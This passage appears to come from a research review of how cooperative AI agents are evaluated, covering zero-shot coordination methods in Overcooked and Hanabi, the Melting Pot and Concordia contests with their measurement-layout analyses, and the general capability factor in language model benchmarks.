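Jha's team first tried the idea in a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and score points while they stand on two different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so there are two equally good conventions. The researchers trained agents on random positions, excluding the fixed version, and then tested them on the fixed version in pairs that had not trained together. The agents scored 0.931, where perfect coordination would score 0.955. Agents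 trained by Fictitious Co-Play on the fixed version scored lower on it, and they failed when the squares moved.

This success looked less general when the researchers added two pink squares to the game, so that the agents could score on either colour. The score with strangers in the fixed version fell to 0.404, still above the 0.251 for population training and 0.083 for plain self-play. Varied layouts seem to remove conventions that depend on position, but they may leave others, such as a preference for pink.

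For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that generates kitchens. It keeps only the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and puts a plate pile, an onion pile, a pot and a serving point where the cooks can reach them. It then adds a second set of these objects, places the cooks and sometimes rotates the kitchen. In the two kitchens with a dividing wall, it puts one cook on each side. The program can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. An earlier project by Ruhdorfer and colleagues did not rule out unsolvable kitchens, and found that agents did poorly with new partners in new kitchens. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also checks that its kitchens are solvable, but uses only 6,000.

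The five standard kitchens were held out for testing. They are more familiar to the agents than the figure of 10¹⁷ suggests, because the program reuses their walls and rejects a kitchen only if its objects are in the same places as in a test kitchen. An agent tested in Counter Circuit has therefore already practised walking round the same central counter, with the pots and onions in different places. Another 100 test kitchens came from the same program.

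Jha's team compared Cross-Environment Cooperation with plain self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and Efficient End-to-End Training. They used each of the other three methods to train separate agents for each of the five standard kitchens, and trained every agent for 3 billion steps. With unfamiliar partners in those kitchens, the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents averaged 130.5 points, more than the agents from any other method, even though those agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. In the 100 generated kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen by Fictitious Co-Play or Efficient End-to-End Training scored zero.

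When the researchers gave some agents another 100 million training steps in one standard kitchen, the agents scored higher there with unfamiliar partners, but their average in the generated kitchens fell to 41.7, below that of agents without the extra training. The researchers also tried varying the partners along with the kitchens, by adding the random moves from Efficient End-to-End Training, but this cut the average in the standard kitchens from 130.5 to 28.2. They think the combination needed a larger network and longer training.

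### Trials with people

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, half to play in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. Each person played short games with agents from the different methods in random order. Agents from Cross-Environment Cooperation, which had never trained in these two kitchens, scored higher with people than agents from Fictitious Co-Play, which had. They scored somewhat lower than agents from Efficient End-to-End Training, but people found them the most adaptable and least frustrating partners.

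The agents also collided with people less often than the others. Jha's team suggest that the agents had learned a general norm of keeping out of a partner's way, even when that meant scoring fewer points. But a cook that does less work has fewer chances to collide, and the researchers counted total collisions rather than collisions per soup. The ratings are better evidence, since people probably wouldn't call an idle cook the best at coordinating with them.

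### Varying partners and kitchens together

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports a more successful way to combine the two kinds of variety, called Cross Environment Co-Play. Two of its researchers also worked on Cross-Environment Cooperation. The team first trained eight agents by self-play in generated kitchens and set two aside for testing. They then trained a new agent, again in generated kitchens, with copies of the other six as partners, saved early, midway and late in their training. The new agent also had to predict the game's next state from its memory and its own move. Because the next state also depends on what the partner does, the agent had to learn to anticipate its partner.

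The clearest result comes from a foraging game that closely resembles the colour game. There are two goals, and the agents score only when both stand on the same one. Agents trained with plain self-play or Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. Agents trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation handled new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with Cross Environment Co-Play. Varied layouts had not prevented the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents from forming incompatible conventions. In Dual Destination, by contrast, varied layouts were almost enough. One possible reason is that agents in Dual Destination need different squares, so a simple rule such as "go to the nearest" often separates them, whereas in the foraging game the same rule can send them to different goals when they need to meet.

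Cross Environment Co-Play also had the highest average score with strangers in the five standard kitchens and in 100 generated ones. In a trial with 73 people in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, it scored significantly higher than five other methods. The trial did not include Efficient End-to-End Training, which had the best scores with people in the earlier trial.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from more varied partners. The researchers measured how differently members of each population acted in the same situation, with 0 meaning identical behaviour. The partners for Cross Environment Co-Play averaged 0.299, compared with 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.429 for the most varied population. Removing the prediction task lowered scores with strangers, so part of the gain came from learning to anticipate partners. The method also needs much more computation, because each partner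 trains for 3 billion steps before the new agent starts.

### Variety without new kitchens

Kang and colleagues created varied partners without changing the kitchen. In their method, State-Blocked Coordination, a partner loses points when the game comes close to a designated state, such as one with a cook on a particular square. Its reward at each step is

r − α / (d + ε)

where r is the ordinary reward, d is the distance from the blocked state, α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the blocked square is on the usual route, the partner learns a detour. Blocking different states produces partners that go round the kitchen in different ways but still make soup. As training continues, the program less often blocks states that are essential to the task, such as the one in which a cook picks up a plate.

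The agent that the researchers later test earns only the ordinary reward. It practises half the time with copies of itself and half the time with partners that are avoiding something, without being told what. In Counter Circuit, the full method averaged 168 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 69 when the agent practised without the copies and 38 when it practised without the other partners.

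Kang's team trained ten agents with each method. The table gives the average score with copies, followed by the average with strangers:

| Kitchen | Plain self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-Environment Cooperation | State-Blocked Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 82 / 52 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 203 / 175 | 333 / 316 |
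| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 221 / 219 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 112 / 81 | 193 / 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 / 499 | 498 / 479 | 283 / 251 | 500 / 493 |

State-Blocked Coordination also did best with partners trained by other methods. In a trial with 40 people, it beat six other methods in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery. But each agent played in the same kitchen it had trained in. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen after comparing results there, which probably inflates the scores somewhat.

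These results show that an agent can learn to cooperate well with new partners without learning anything about other kitchens. Agents trained with State-Blocked Coordination may well be helpless in a new kitchen, as the other agents trained in a single kitchen were, even though their scores with new partners might suggest the most general cooperative ability in the table.

The table also conflicts with the original results for Cross-Environment Cooperation. In the table, this method does worse with strangers than Fictitious Co-Play in four of the five kitchens. Kang's team used the original code for Cross-Environment Cooperation but trained Fictitious Co-Play for 30 million steps, whereas Jha and colleagues had trained it for 3 billion. Nobody has shown whether this difference explains the conflicting results, so the evidence that training in varied kitchens prepares agents to coordinate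 with strangers better than training with varied partners remains weak.

There is stronger evidence that training in varied kitchens makes agents less dependent on a familiar partner. In Counter Circuit, an agent trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation scored 37% lower with a stranger than with a copy of itself, while an agent trained with plain self-play scored 80% lower. The main weakness of Cross-Environment Cooperation there was that its agents scored low even with a copy, getting 82 points compared with 158 for self-play agents that had specialised in that kitchen.

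### From two-player to five-player Hanabi

Hanabi offers a different test, because the number of players changes the best strategy but not the rules. Five players, for example, must share the same eight hint tokens that two players would. But some lessons apply to teams of any size. Each colour has only one 5, so a player who learns that a card is a 5 should never discard it.

Earlier agents could not attempt this transfer because they received the state of the game as a string of bits whose layout depended on the number of players, and they chose from a fixed list of actions. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) described the game in text instead, so an extra player only adds a few lines. Their agent can handle any number of actions because it scores each available action separately, multiplying a list of numbers representing the situation with a list representing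 the action.

Teams that mixed agents trained on different numbers of players played well together, and agents trained on larger games tended to be more capable overall. Agents that used the text description but kept a fixed list of actions transferred less well. In games with three, four and five players, agents from separate training runs also scored above 15 out of 25 together, although they had trained only by self-play. In two-player games, they scored about as well with agents they had not trained with as with copies of themselves.

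Changing how the agent reads the game and chooses its actions thus removed much of what had looked like a failure to cooperate. In the text version, swapping the colours changes only a few words, so the agent can more easily treat the two games alike. An evaluator who sees poor transfer should therefore check whether the agent can understand the new game before concluding that it lacks cooperative ability.

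The Hanabi result is limited because each method was run only three times and every mixed team included at least one agent trained on that number of players, and that agent may have helped the others. Playing with people is also harder. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests agents with human-like partners in two-player and three-player Hanabi and reports that current methods have significant difficulty. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends Overcooked to as many as five players. Its method coordinated better than self-play when part of the team was unfamiliar.

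### Which kinds of transfer researchers have shown

| What changed after training | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Agents from State-Blocked Coordination kept 68% to nearly 100% of their self-play score (Kang and colleagues) | Same kitchen in training and test |
| Partner and positions of objects in Overcooked | Average of 130.5 in five held-out kitchens (Jha and colleagues) | The training kitchens had the same walls |
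| Partner and positions of goals in a foraging game | Cross Environment Co-Play scored about twice as much as Cross-Environment Cooperation (*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*) | Only two goals to choose from |
| Number of players in Hanabi | Teams that mixed agents from different settings played well (Sudhakar and colleagues) | Each team included a specialist |
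| From one cooperative game to another with different rules | Not tested in these studies | |
| From a common-interest game to a mixed-motive game | Not tested in these studies | |
| From a cooperative game to a task for one player | Not tested in these studies | |

Several of these studies used more than one game, but they did not move a trained agent between games. State-Blocked Coordination, for example, worked in both Overcooked and the game with four goals, but it trained different agents for each. This is evidence that the training method is widely useful. To show a general cooperative ability, the same agent would have to cooperate well in a new game. The Melting Pot contest is also useful for this question because it tested agents with unfamiliar co-players in mixed-motive games, which add conflicts of interest.

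### Cooperation or better navigation

Success in 100 unfamiliar kitchens shows that an agent has learned more than a route through one kitchen. But all the kitchens have the same recipe, controls and reward, so the result could reflect skill at Overcooked rather than a general ability to cooperate. Much of the improvement may also have little to do with partners, because the agents that scored zero in the generated kitchens could not make a single soup, and in many of those kitchens one cook can make soup alone.

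Forced Coordination is more informative because neither cook can deliver a soup without the other. Agents from Cross-Environment Cooperation averaged 81 points there with unfamiliar partners, or about four soups, while self-play agents that had specialised in that kitchen averaged 10. But the higher-scoring agents may have learned only to put things on the counter and pick up whatever appears there, which would work with almost any partner in this game but would be useless in most other games.

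A small gap between self-play and cross-play is not enough either, because an agent that ignores its partner will do equally well with anyone. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work alone, one method that Kang and colleagues tested scored an average of 240 both with copies of itself and with unfamiliar partners, while other methods reached about 500.

A better test uses situations in which the best move depends on the partner. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) requires this of any study of whether agents model their partners. The analysis of Cross Environment Co-Play nearly meets this requirement. The researchers compared an agent's moves in the same state with partners from early, middle and late in training. In one state in Coordination Ring, one pot needed one onion and another needed two. With a well-trained partner, the agent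 tended to put its onion in the emptier pot, which was closer, apparently expecting the partner to add the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to finish the fuller pot itself. In all five kitchens, the agents' moves depended on the partner's level of training more than chance would explain.

Navigation alone can't produce this pattern, because the kitchen was the same and only the partner differed. This pattern is the best evidence in these studies that an agent learned something about partners. The agent's knowledge seems fairly crude, since its memory recorded the partner's broad level of skill rather than the partner's particular intentions.

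Researchers could measure how much navigation contributes by training a control agent alone in the same generated kitchens for the same number of steps. In the divided kitchens, a simple program could pass it whatever it needed. If this agent did as well with strangers as one trained with a partner, the benefit of varied kitchens would come from better cooking and route-finding. If it did much worse, the partner-trained agent must have learned something beyond those skills from practicing with a partner.

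A test in a different game is harder to arrange. The Overcooked agents receive a nine-by-nine grid and choose among six moves, so they have no way to read a Hanabi hand. Researchers would have to adapt the network and then train it briefly in the new game. They could compare agents with different earlier training, both in a new team game and in a new game for one player. Suppose that the scores after this brief training were as follows:

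| Earlier training | New team game | New solo game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 |
| Kitchens, alone | 55 | 75 |
| Kitchens, with a partner | 70 | 76 |

Training an agent alone in kitchens adds 15 points in both games, which suggests a general benefit such as better planning. Training it with a partner adds another 15 points in the team game but only 1 in the solo game. This 14-point difference would be evidence of a skill specific to working with others that carries over to new rules. If the partner had added 15 points in both games, the agent would merely have learned more from the harder training.

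*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* comes closest so far to training an agent on some cooperative games and testing it on others. It trained a small language model on Hanabi data, and the model improved both at cooperative tasks and at skills that have little to do with cooperation. Without a second model trained on equally demanding solo puzzles, nobody can tell how much of the improvement at cooperative tasks came from learning to cooperate.

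## Contests with held-out games and unfamiliar partners

In most transfer experiments, one laboratory designs the agents, the partners and the test. In a contest, outside teams build the agents, and the organisers test them with co-players that the teams have not seen. Two contests have tried to measure general cooperative intelligence this way, both in mixed-motive games. The Melting Pot contest of 2023 used small video games, and the Concordia Contest of 2024 used stories that language model agents act out in text.

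Neither contest held back a whole game. Melting Pot's final test used the same four games as the practice rounds, with new co-players. Concordia's used the same five types of story, with new co-players, times, places and group sizes. The results are therefore evidence about whether agents can cooperate with strangers, but much weaker evidence about whether they can cooperate under new rules.

### Residents and visitors

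Both contests place the agents being tested, called focal agents, in a game environment (a substrate) with a background population of other agents. The focal agents are sometimes the majority, called residents, and sometimes the minority, called visitors.

Clean Up, one of the Melting Pot games, shows why an evaluator needs both modes. Seven players share an orchard and a river. They earn points by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans the river, and cleaning earns nothing. An agent that always eats does very well as a visitor among altruists who clean, but badly as a resident among copies of itself, because hardly anyone cleans and the apples stop growing. To score well in both modes, agents have to share the cleaning among themselves and notice what strangers are doing.

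The background players vary too. In the prisoner's dilemma game, some cooperate until another player defects on them once, then defect against everyone for the rest of the game. Others tolerate one defection but not two. An agent that defects once as a test will therefore lose the cooperation of the first group but not the second. The organisers trained such players by rewarding particular behaviour, such as cleaning only while others clean, and rejected those that failed to learn it.

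*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes the test suite behind the first contest, assumes that agents already know the substrate, so the test isolates how they handle unfamiliar co-players. An earlier paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), suggested that success seems to require an understanding of trust, forgiveness and reciprocity. The contest tested that suggestion.

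### How a team won the Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the four games. Besides Clean Up, there is a prisoner's dilemma in which eight players collect green tokens to cooperate or red tokens to defect before they meet. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players with different favourite berries do best if most of them plant the same colour. In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls and can also break them down and remove one another from the game.

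Teams practised on 22 public scenarios. The final test had 51 others, and 23 teams took part. An entry's score was the average return of its focal agents, rescaled so that 1 matched the best existing method and 0 the worst. Eight teams scored above 1. The test was only partly held out, because for ten days beforehand teams could submit agents, see their scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and change them.

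The team that won the contest in cooperative intelligence wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents, and adjusted the rules after watching how they performed. In Territory: Rooms, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They took any neighbour that did not do the same to be a stranger, and tried to remove it and take its walls. In Clean Up, the team assigned two agents to clean, but they left to eat once they had seen two or three other players in the water. In the prisoner's dilemma, its agents defected by default, collecting red tokens whenever they could see any.

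At least two other leading teams gave their agents ways to recognise one another. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only background player and then shared the territory peacefully. In another, focal agents lined up to identify each other, started cleaning so that a reciprocating background player would join in, and then left it to clean while they ate.

Trivedi and colleagues had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But the score counted only what the focal agents earned, and teams with high scores often left the background players badly off. The organisers had chosen scenarios in which an agent could do well while helping others, but agents could also do well by harming them. The organisers concluded that a future contest should also measure the effect on the background players. They also suggested ranking teams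 game by game, because the top two teams had excelled in some games and done very badly in others.

Even a better score would be weak evidence that an agent has a general ability, because each team submitted different agents for each game. A high total shows that a team could build good players for four games, but no agent had to transfer anything between games.

### The measurement layout, line by line

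A total score also cannot show why an entry did well. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to find out with a measurement layout, a statistical model that infers an agent's abilities from its scores and from what each scenario demands. The contest's organisers had marked each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions. The analysis used seven of them. For each entry, the model is:

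θ(j) ~ Beta(1, 1)

ρ ~ Beta(5, 1)

λ(i, j) = [1 − δ(i, j)] ρ + δ(i, j) θ(j)

Λ(i) = λ(i, 1) × λ(i, 2) × … × λ(i, 7)

ν ~ HalfNormal(5)

p(i) ~ Beta(Λ(i) ν, [1 − Λ(i)] ν)

In the first line, θ(j) is the entry's ability to meet demand j, on a scale from 0 to 1. Beta(1, 1) makes every value equally likely before the model is fitted to any scores.

The second line introduces ρ, the base chance, which describes how well the entry does when a demand is absent. The researchers chose Beta(5, 1), which favours high values and has a mean of 0.83, because they expected agents to do well when a scenario requires no cooperation.

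In the third line, the marker δ(i, j) is 1 if scenario i contains demand j and 0 if it doesn't. The entry's local performance λ(i, j) equals its ability θ(j) if the demand is present and the base chance otherwise.

The fourth line multiplies the seven local performances to give the expected score, Λ(i), so strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another. An entry with a reciprocity of 0.1 will do badly in any scenario that requires reciprocity, no matter how forgiving the entry is.

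In the last two lines, the observed score p(i) varies randomly around Λ(i), and a larger ν means less variation. Each score is the average over a block of five episodes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Most entries played 80 episodes of each of the 51 scenarios, which gives 16 blocks per scenario and 816 scores per entry. The researchers fitted the model to 653 of these scores and kept the other 163 to test its predictions.

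### An agent that wins with the weaker ability

Suppose that agent A has a base chance of 0.90 and a reciprocity of 0.5, while agent B has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity of only 0.4. Their expected scores are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario with no demands | 0.90⁷ = 0.48 | 0.95⁷ = 0.70 |
| Scenario that demands only reciprocity | 0.5 × 0.90⁶ = 0.27 | 0.4 × 0.95⁶ = 0.29 |

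B wins both scenarios, including the one that requires the ability in which it is weaker. Its small lead in base chance counts six times in that scenario, and A would need a reciprocity of 0.55 to tie. A contest of these two scenarios would rank B first, and readers would probably conclude that B is the better cooperator.

The example also shows that the expected score in an undemanding scenario can be well below the base chance. With seven demands in the model, a base chance of 0.90 means an expected score of 0.48. If the researchers had kept 13 demands, the same base chance would mean 0.25. Small differences in base chance between entries therefore correspond to large differences in performance.

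### What the profiles of the entries show

The contest results resemble the example. Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, convention following and a demand labelled "prosocial newcomers". The researchers suggest that leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. The winner's hard-coded rules fit this explanation, and several entries trained by reinforcement learning had similarly high base chances.

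But a higher estimated ability does not always mean better cooperation. One of Team 2's entries had a base chance of 0.853 and a newcomers ability of 0.379. One of Team 11's entries, among the weakest in the contest, had a base chance of 0.742 and a newcomers ability of 0.781. When nothing is demanded, the model gives expected scores of 0.33 for Team 2's entry and 0.12 for Team 11's. When only the newcomers demand is present, the expected scores are 0.15 and 0.13, so Team 11's entry is expected to do slightly worse even though its estimated newcomers ability is about twice as high.

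The model reaches this result by assuming that general skill multiplies the score in every scenario. If newcomer scenarios are so hard that every entry scores about 0.14, the model has to assign the lowest newcomers ability to the entries with the highest base chances. The estimates largely fit this pattern, with a correlation of −0.91 between newcomers ability and base chance across all 26 entries. For this ability, the finding that weak entries were better cooperators may therefore come mostly from the multiplication assumption.

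The evidence on reciprocity is stronger. Trivedi and colleagues identify an entry from Team 1 as the best in aggregate score, so it was probably the hard-coded winner. The following table compares it with an entry from Team 4, using expected scores calculated from the published estimates:

| | Team 1 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Ability as a visitor | 0.974 | 0.508 |
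| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.820 |
| Expected score with no demands | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Expected score as a visitor only | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Expected score with reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Here the order of the two entries reverses. Team 1's entry does more than twice as well as Team 4's when visiting, while Team 4's does much better where reciprocity is needed. The model's ranges for the two entries don't overlap on either ability, so the differences are unlikely to be luck. Team 1's low reciprocity also makes sense if its agents preferred to collect red tokens.

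### Problems with the profiles

The researchers began with 16 demands. Three appeared in exactly the same scenarios as another demand (ostracism matched time pressure, for instance), which left 13. The researchers then kept only the seven associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder.

This rule removes any ability that most entries already had. If agents shared resources easily, scenarios that demand sharing would have average or high scores, and the demand would be dropped. The rule also makes the remaining demands almost certain to appear difficult. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded demands might represent important abilities, but say they had too little data to include them.

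The discarded demands also affect the base chance. They include being a resident, defence and flexibility, so a scenario with no demands in the model may still involve any of these. In a resident scenario, most of an entry's score depends on how well its copies cooperate with one another. Some of the base chance could therefore reflect cooperation within the group, which the leading teams were very good at.

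The profiles also cover only entries for which the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in test scores (R² above 0.25). This makes them a biased sample for deciding whether agents in general have such abilities, because it leaves out the entries whose results the abilities failed to explain. The cutoff is sensible for describing the entries that pass it, since a profile that predicts nothing is uninformative.

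The test scores were also easier to predict than scores from a new scenario would be. Each scenario supplied 16 scores, and 653 is not a multiple of 16, so the researchers did not divide the data by whole scenarios. If they divided it at random, nearly every scenario supplied scores for both fitting and testing. The model would then have predicted further episodes of scenarios it had been fitted on, which a list of past averages could do as well.

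The model also leaves out the four games. If the prisoner's dilemma and Clean Up are the main games that require reciprocity, the reciprocity estimate may partly measure skill at those games. In an earlier analysis of eight entries, Trivedi and colleagues included the games as demands. Their layout had an average squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.042 for predicting an entry's mean and 0.012 for a method that combines many decision trees. Two of the three most informative scenario features in the decision-tree method were whether the game was Clean Up and whether it was Territory: Rooms.

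### The Concordia Contest

Many of the same organisers ran the Concordia Contest, and Smith and colleagues published the results in December 2025. It was a better test of general ability in one respect, because each team entered a single agent for all five substrates. The agents act by describing their intended actions in words. A language model called the game master determines what happens, and another model scores the outcome.

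Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. Each team wrote a scaffold that ran on the same language model, Google's small Gemma 2 9B, with a limit on how often it could call the model at each step. One scaffold chose among several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents, another rated each option by how much it might lose, and the eventual winner looked for common ground between the other players while accounting for its own profit.

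On 14 held-out scenarios, the average agent scored 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. Only five agents were significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Average scores varied widely between scenarios and were close to 0.9 in one.

Several teams said their agents did much better on the development scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues think this may reflect overfitting, with teams tuning their scaffolds to the scenarios they could practise on. That is plausible, since teams submitted repeatedly and watched a public leaderboard. But the held-out scenarios also included some uncooperative populations that were missing from the development phase, and the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through the contest. Either of these could have lowered scores even without overfitting.

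### What a single model controls for

Every team used Gemma 2 9B, so an agent cannot have won because its underlying model was better at arithmetic or reading. If teams had chosen their own models, those with the largest budgets would probably have won, and nobody could have told whether their agents were better at cooperating or just more capable.

It does not remove general capability altogether, because a scaffold can supply some. The agent that came second in the final built a structured picture of the situation from its observations, then used game theory to reason about it. This would help with many tasks that involve no cooperation, but the contest included no solitary tasks to test this. Engineering skill seems to have mattered too. Teams that rated their programming ability highly tended to finish higher (the correlation with final rank was −0.81, where rank 1 is best), while self-rated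 knowledge of game theory made little difference.

Testing with a single model also doesn't show how much the results depend on that model. A scaffold that makes the model work through payoffs in small steps may gain ten points with Gemma 2 9B and nothing with a model that does this unprompted, so the ranking of the scaffolds could change with a different model. Participants often found that their agents said one thing and did another, which may be a weakness of a small model rather than of the scaffold. Since far stronger models are now available, the score of 0.426 is not a useful estimate of what language model agents can do today.

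Nor can the contest show whether more capable models cooperate better, because capability hardly varied. That question needs a comparison across models.

### What the tags measure

The organisers tagged each substrate with the abilities they thought it required. They did so before the contest began, so the results could not have influenced the tags:

| Substrate | What the players do | Tags |
|---|---|---|
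| Reality Show | Talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub Coordination | Try to meet friends at one pub, though they prefer different ones and some may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
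| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike or go on earning wages | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

Smith and colleagues estimated how much each tag changed the expected score. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered it by 10 to 20 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the contest tests the abilities it was meant to.

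The tags overlap too much to support that conclusion securely. The tags for coordination, hidden information and social networks apply only to Pub Coordination. If agents do badly there, the cause might be the difficulty of agreeing on a pub or pubs closing without warning, and the scores can't distinguish the two unless individual scenarios were tagged differently from their substrate. With the five substrates weighted equally, the calculation tag correlates at 0.67 with the tag for discouraging antisocial behaviour, and the persuasion tag correlates at −0.61 with the negotiation tag. Every substrate is tagged for persuasion, negotiation or both, so no scenario shows how agents would do when neither is involved.

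A tag that lowers every agent's score is also evidence about the scenarios rather than traits of the agents. To learn about traits, researchers need to know whether the agents whose scores drop least in persuasion scenarios also drop least in negotiation scenarios. Smith and colleagues' statistical model allows each tag to lower each agent's score by a different amount and these amounts to be correlated, but they do not discuss the estimated correlations.

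The researchers fitted measurement layouts to the individual agents and included the substrates and the resident and visitor roles, which the Melting Pot analysis by Tešić and colleagues had largely left out. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the rational agent, while the worst agents stood out for their weak ability to discourage antisocial behaviour. As before, the researchers kept only tags that went with lower scores, and profiled only agents for which the model predicted well (here an R² of at least 0.35). For some of the other agents, every model they tried predicted scores less accurately than simply using the agent's own average.

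### How stable the rankings were

If agents differ in a general ability, their ranking should not depend much on their partners or on how the organisers combine the results. Concordia allows a check on both. In the first round, the organisers ranked all 25 agents and the rational agent by Elo, the rating system used in chess. The top five and the rational agent then played one another in a cross-play round.

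Smith and colleagues also recalculated the first-round ranking by other methods. Copeland's method gives an agent a point for each rival that it beats overall. Ranked pairs settles the most one-sided pairings first and builds an order from them. An experimental method called Evaluation without Aggregation treats each run separately instead of averaging the runs. The table gives each finalist's place out of 26 in the first round, and its place out of six in the final:

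| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Without aggregation | Final (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 2 (tied) | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| SSCT super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 (tied) | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| hgyun loss aversion agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 (tied) | 3 |

The agent in2ai_megamind ranked at or near the top of the first round by every method but came last in the final, behind even the rational agent, though the voting methods place it fourth. The overall winner, taehun_cgcal, ranked between second and thirteenth in the first round, depending on the method. Among the five agents, the rank correlation between first-round Elo and the final result is −0.5.

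This is weaker evidence that performance depends on the partner than it looks, because there were only five agents and the organisers had picked them because they all did well. Small differences between such agents can easily reverse by chance. The whole field was also close together. On the usual Elo scale, the 176-point gap between first and last place means the best agent would beat the worst only about 73% of the time, and the 11-point gap between first and second means the best would beat the runner-up about 52% of the time.

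The broad order varied less between ranking methods than the top places did. The same agents tended to rank at the bottom under all the methods, and in2ai_megamind, fluffyagent and SSCT super_agent were always in the top six of the first round. An evaluator could use these rankings to tell a good scaffold from a poor one, but not to choose among the top agents.

### One trait or several

If a single cooperative trait explained the Melting Pot scores, entries that were good visitors should also have been good at reciprocity. Instead, the estimates that Tešić and colleagues list for all 26 entries show a negative correlation between the two, of about −0.8. Entries from the same team resemble each other, so it is fairer to compare averages for the 12 teams, which correlate at about −0.76. Without Team 1, the correlation is about −0.47, which chance could easily produce with 11 teams.

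The model itself may produce part of the negative correlation. When focal agents visit a group of reciprocators, the scenario requires both abilities, and the model predicts the score from their product alone. A visitor ability of 0.9 and a reciprocity of 0.5 give the same predicted score as 0.5 and 0.9. If the model overestimates one ability, it must underestimate the other to fit the score, which pushes the correlation below zero even when the true abilities are unrelated.

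Correlations between other pairs of abilities might suggest a common trait. For example, the estimates for newcomers and time pressure correlate at 0.95. But both estimates are lowest for the entries with the highest base chances, so the same arithmetic that exaggerates Team 11's ability with newcomers could account for most of this correlation.

On balance the profiles favour several abilities over one, chiefly because the order of Team 1 and Team 4 clearly reverses between visiting and reciprocity. This evidence is weak, because the teams could just as easily differ in their disposition to defect as in ability, and because the layout assumes separate abilities without testing whether a single one would do. Researchers could test this with the contest data by fitting a second layout with a single θ in place of all seven, then comparing how well the two layouts predict whole scenarios held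 out of the fitting, preferably all those from one game at a time. If the simpler layout predicted as well, seven abilities would be unnecessary. If neither predicted better than the entry's average score, the abilities would not extend beyond the games used to estimate them.

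## Cooperation scores and general capability in language models

The Concordia teams all built their agents on the same small language model, so differences in general capability could hardly affect their ranking. But most cooperation scores for language models come from comparing different models, whose capability varies widely. A model may then do well at a cooperative game because of the same general capability that helps it at mathematics. Judging that explanation requires knowing how strongly scores on non-social tests correlate with each other, and whether cooperation scores correlate with them too.

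### The general factor in benchmark scores

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics were all positively correlated, and they identified a general factor. They got very similar results when they removed near-copies less strictly, which left samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the factor's share of the variance at about 66%, compared with 40% to 60% for human intelligence tests.

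Newer models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. If the average squared loading is 0.75, a typical loading is √0.75, or about 0.87. A cooperative game that measured only general capability, and did so as well as a typical benchmark, should therefore have a correlation close to 0.87 with a good capability index.

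A much lower correlation would not prove that the game measures something social. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a picture version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, the pattern puzzles that Weidmann and Deming used with people. Scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 benchmarks, although the puzzles involve no cooperation. Many of the models simply had trouble with images. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval is also wide (−0.57 to 0.68), so the true correlation could be substantial.

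### How the factor has changed

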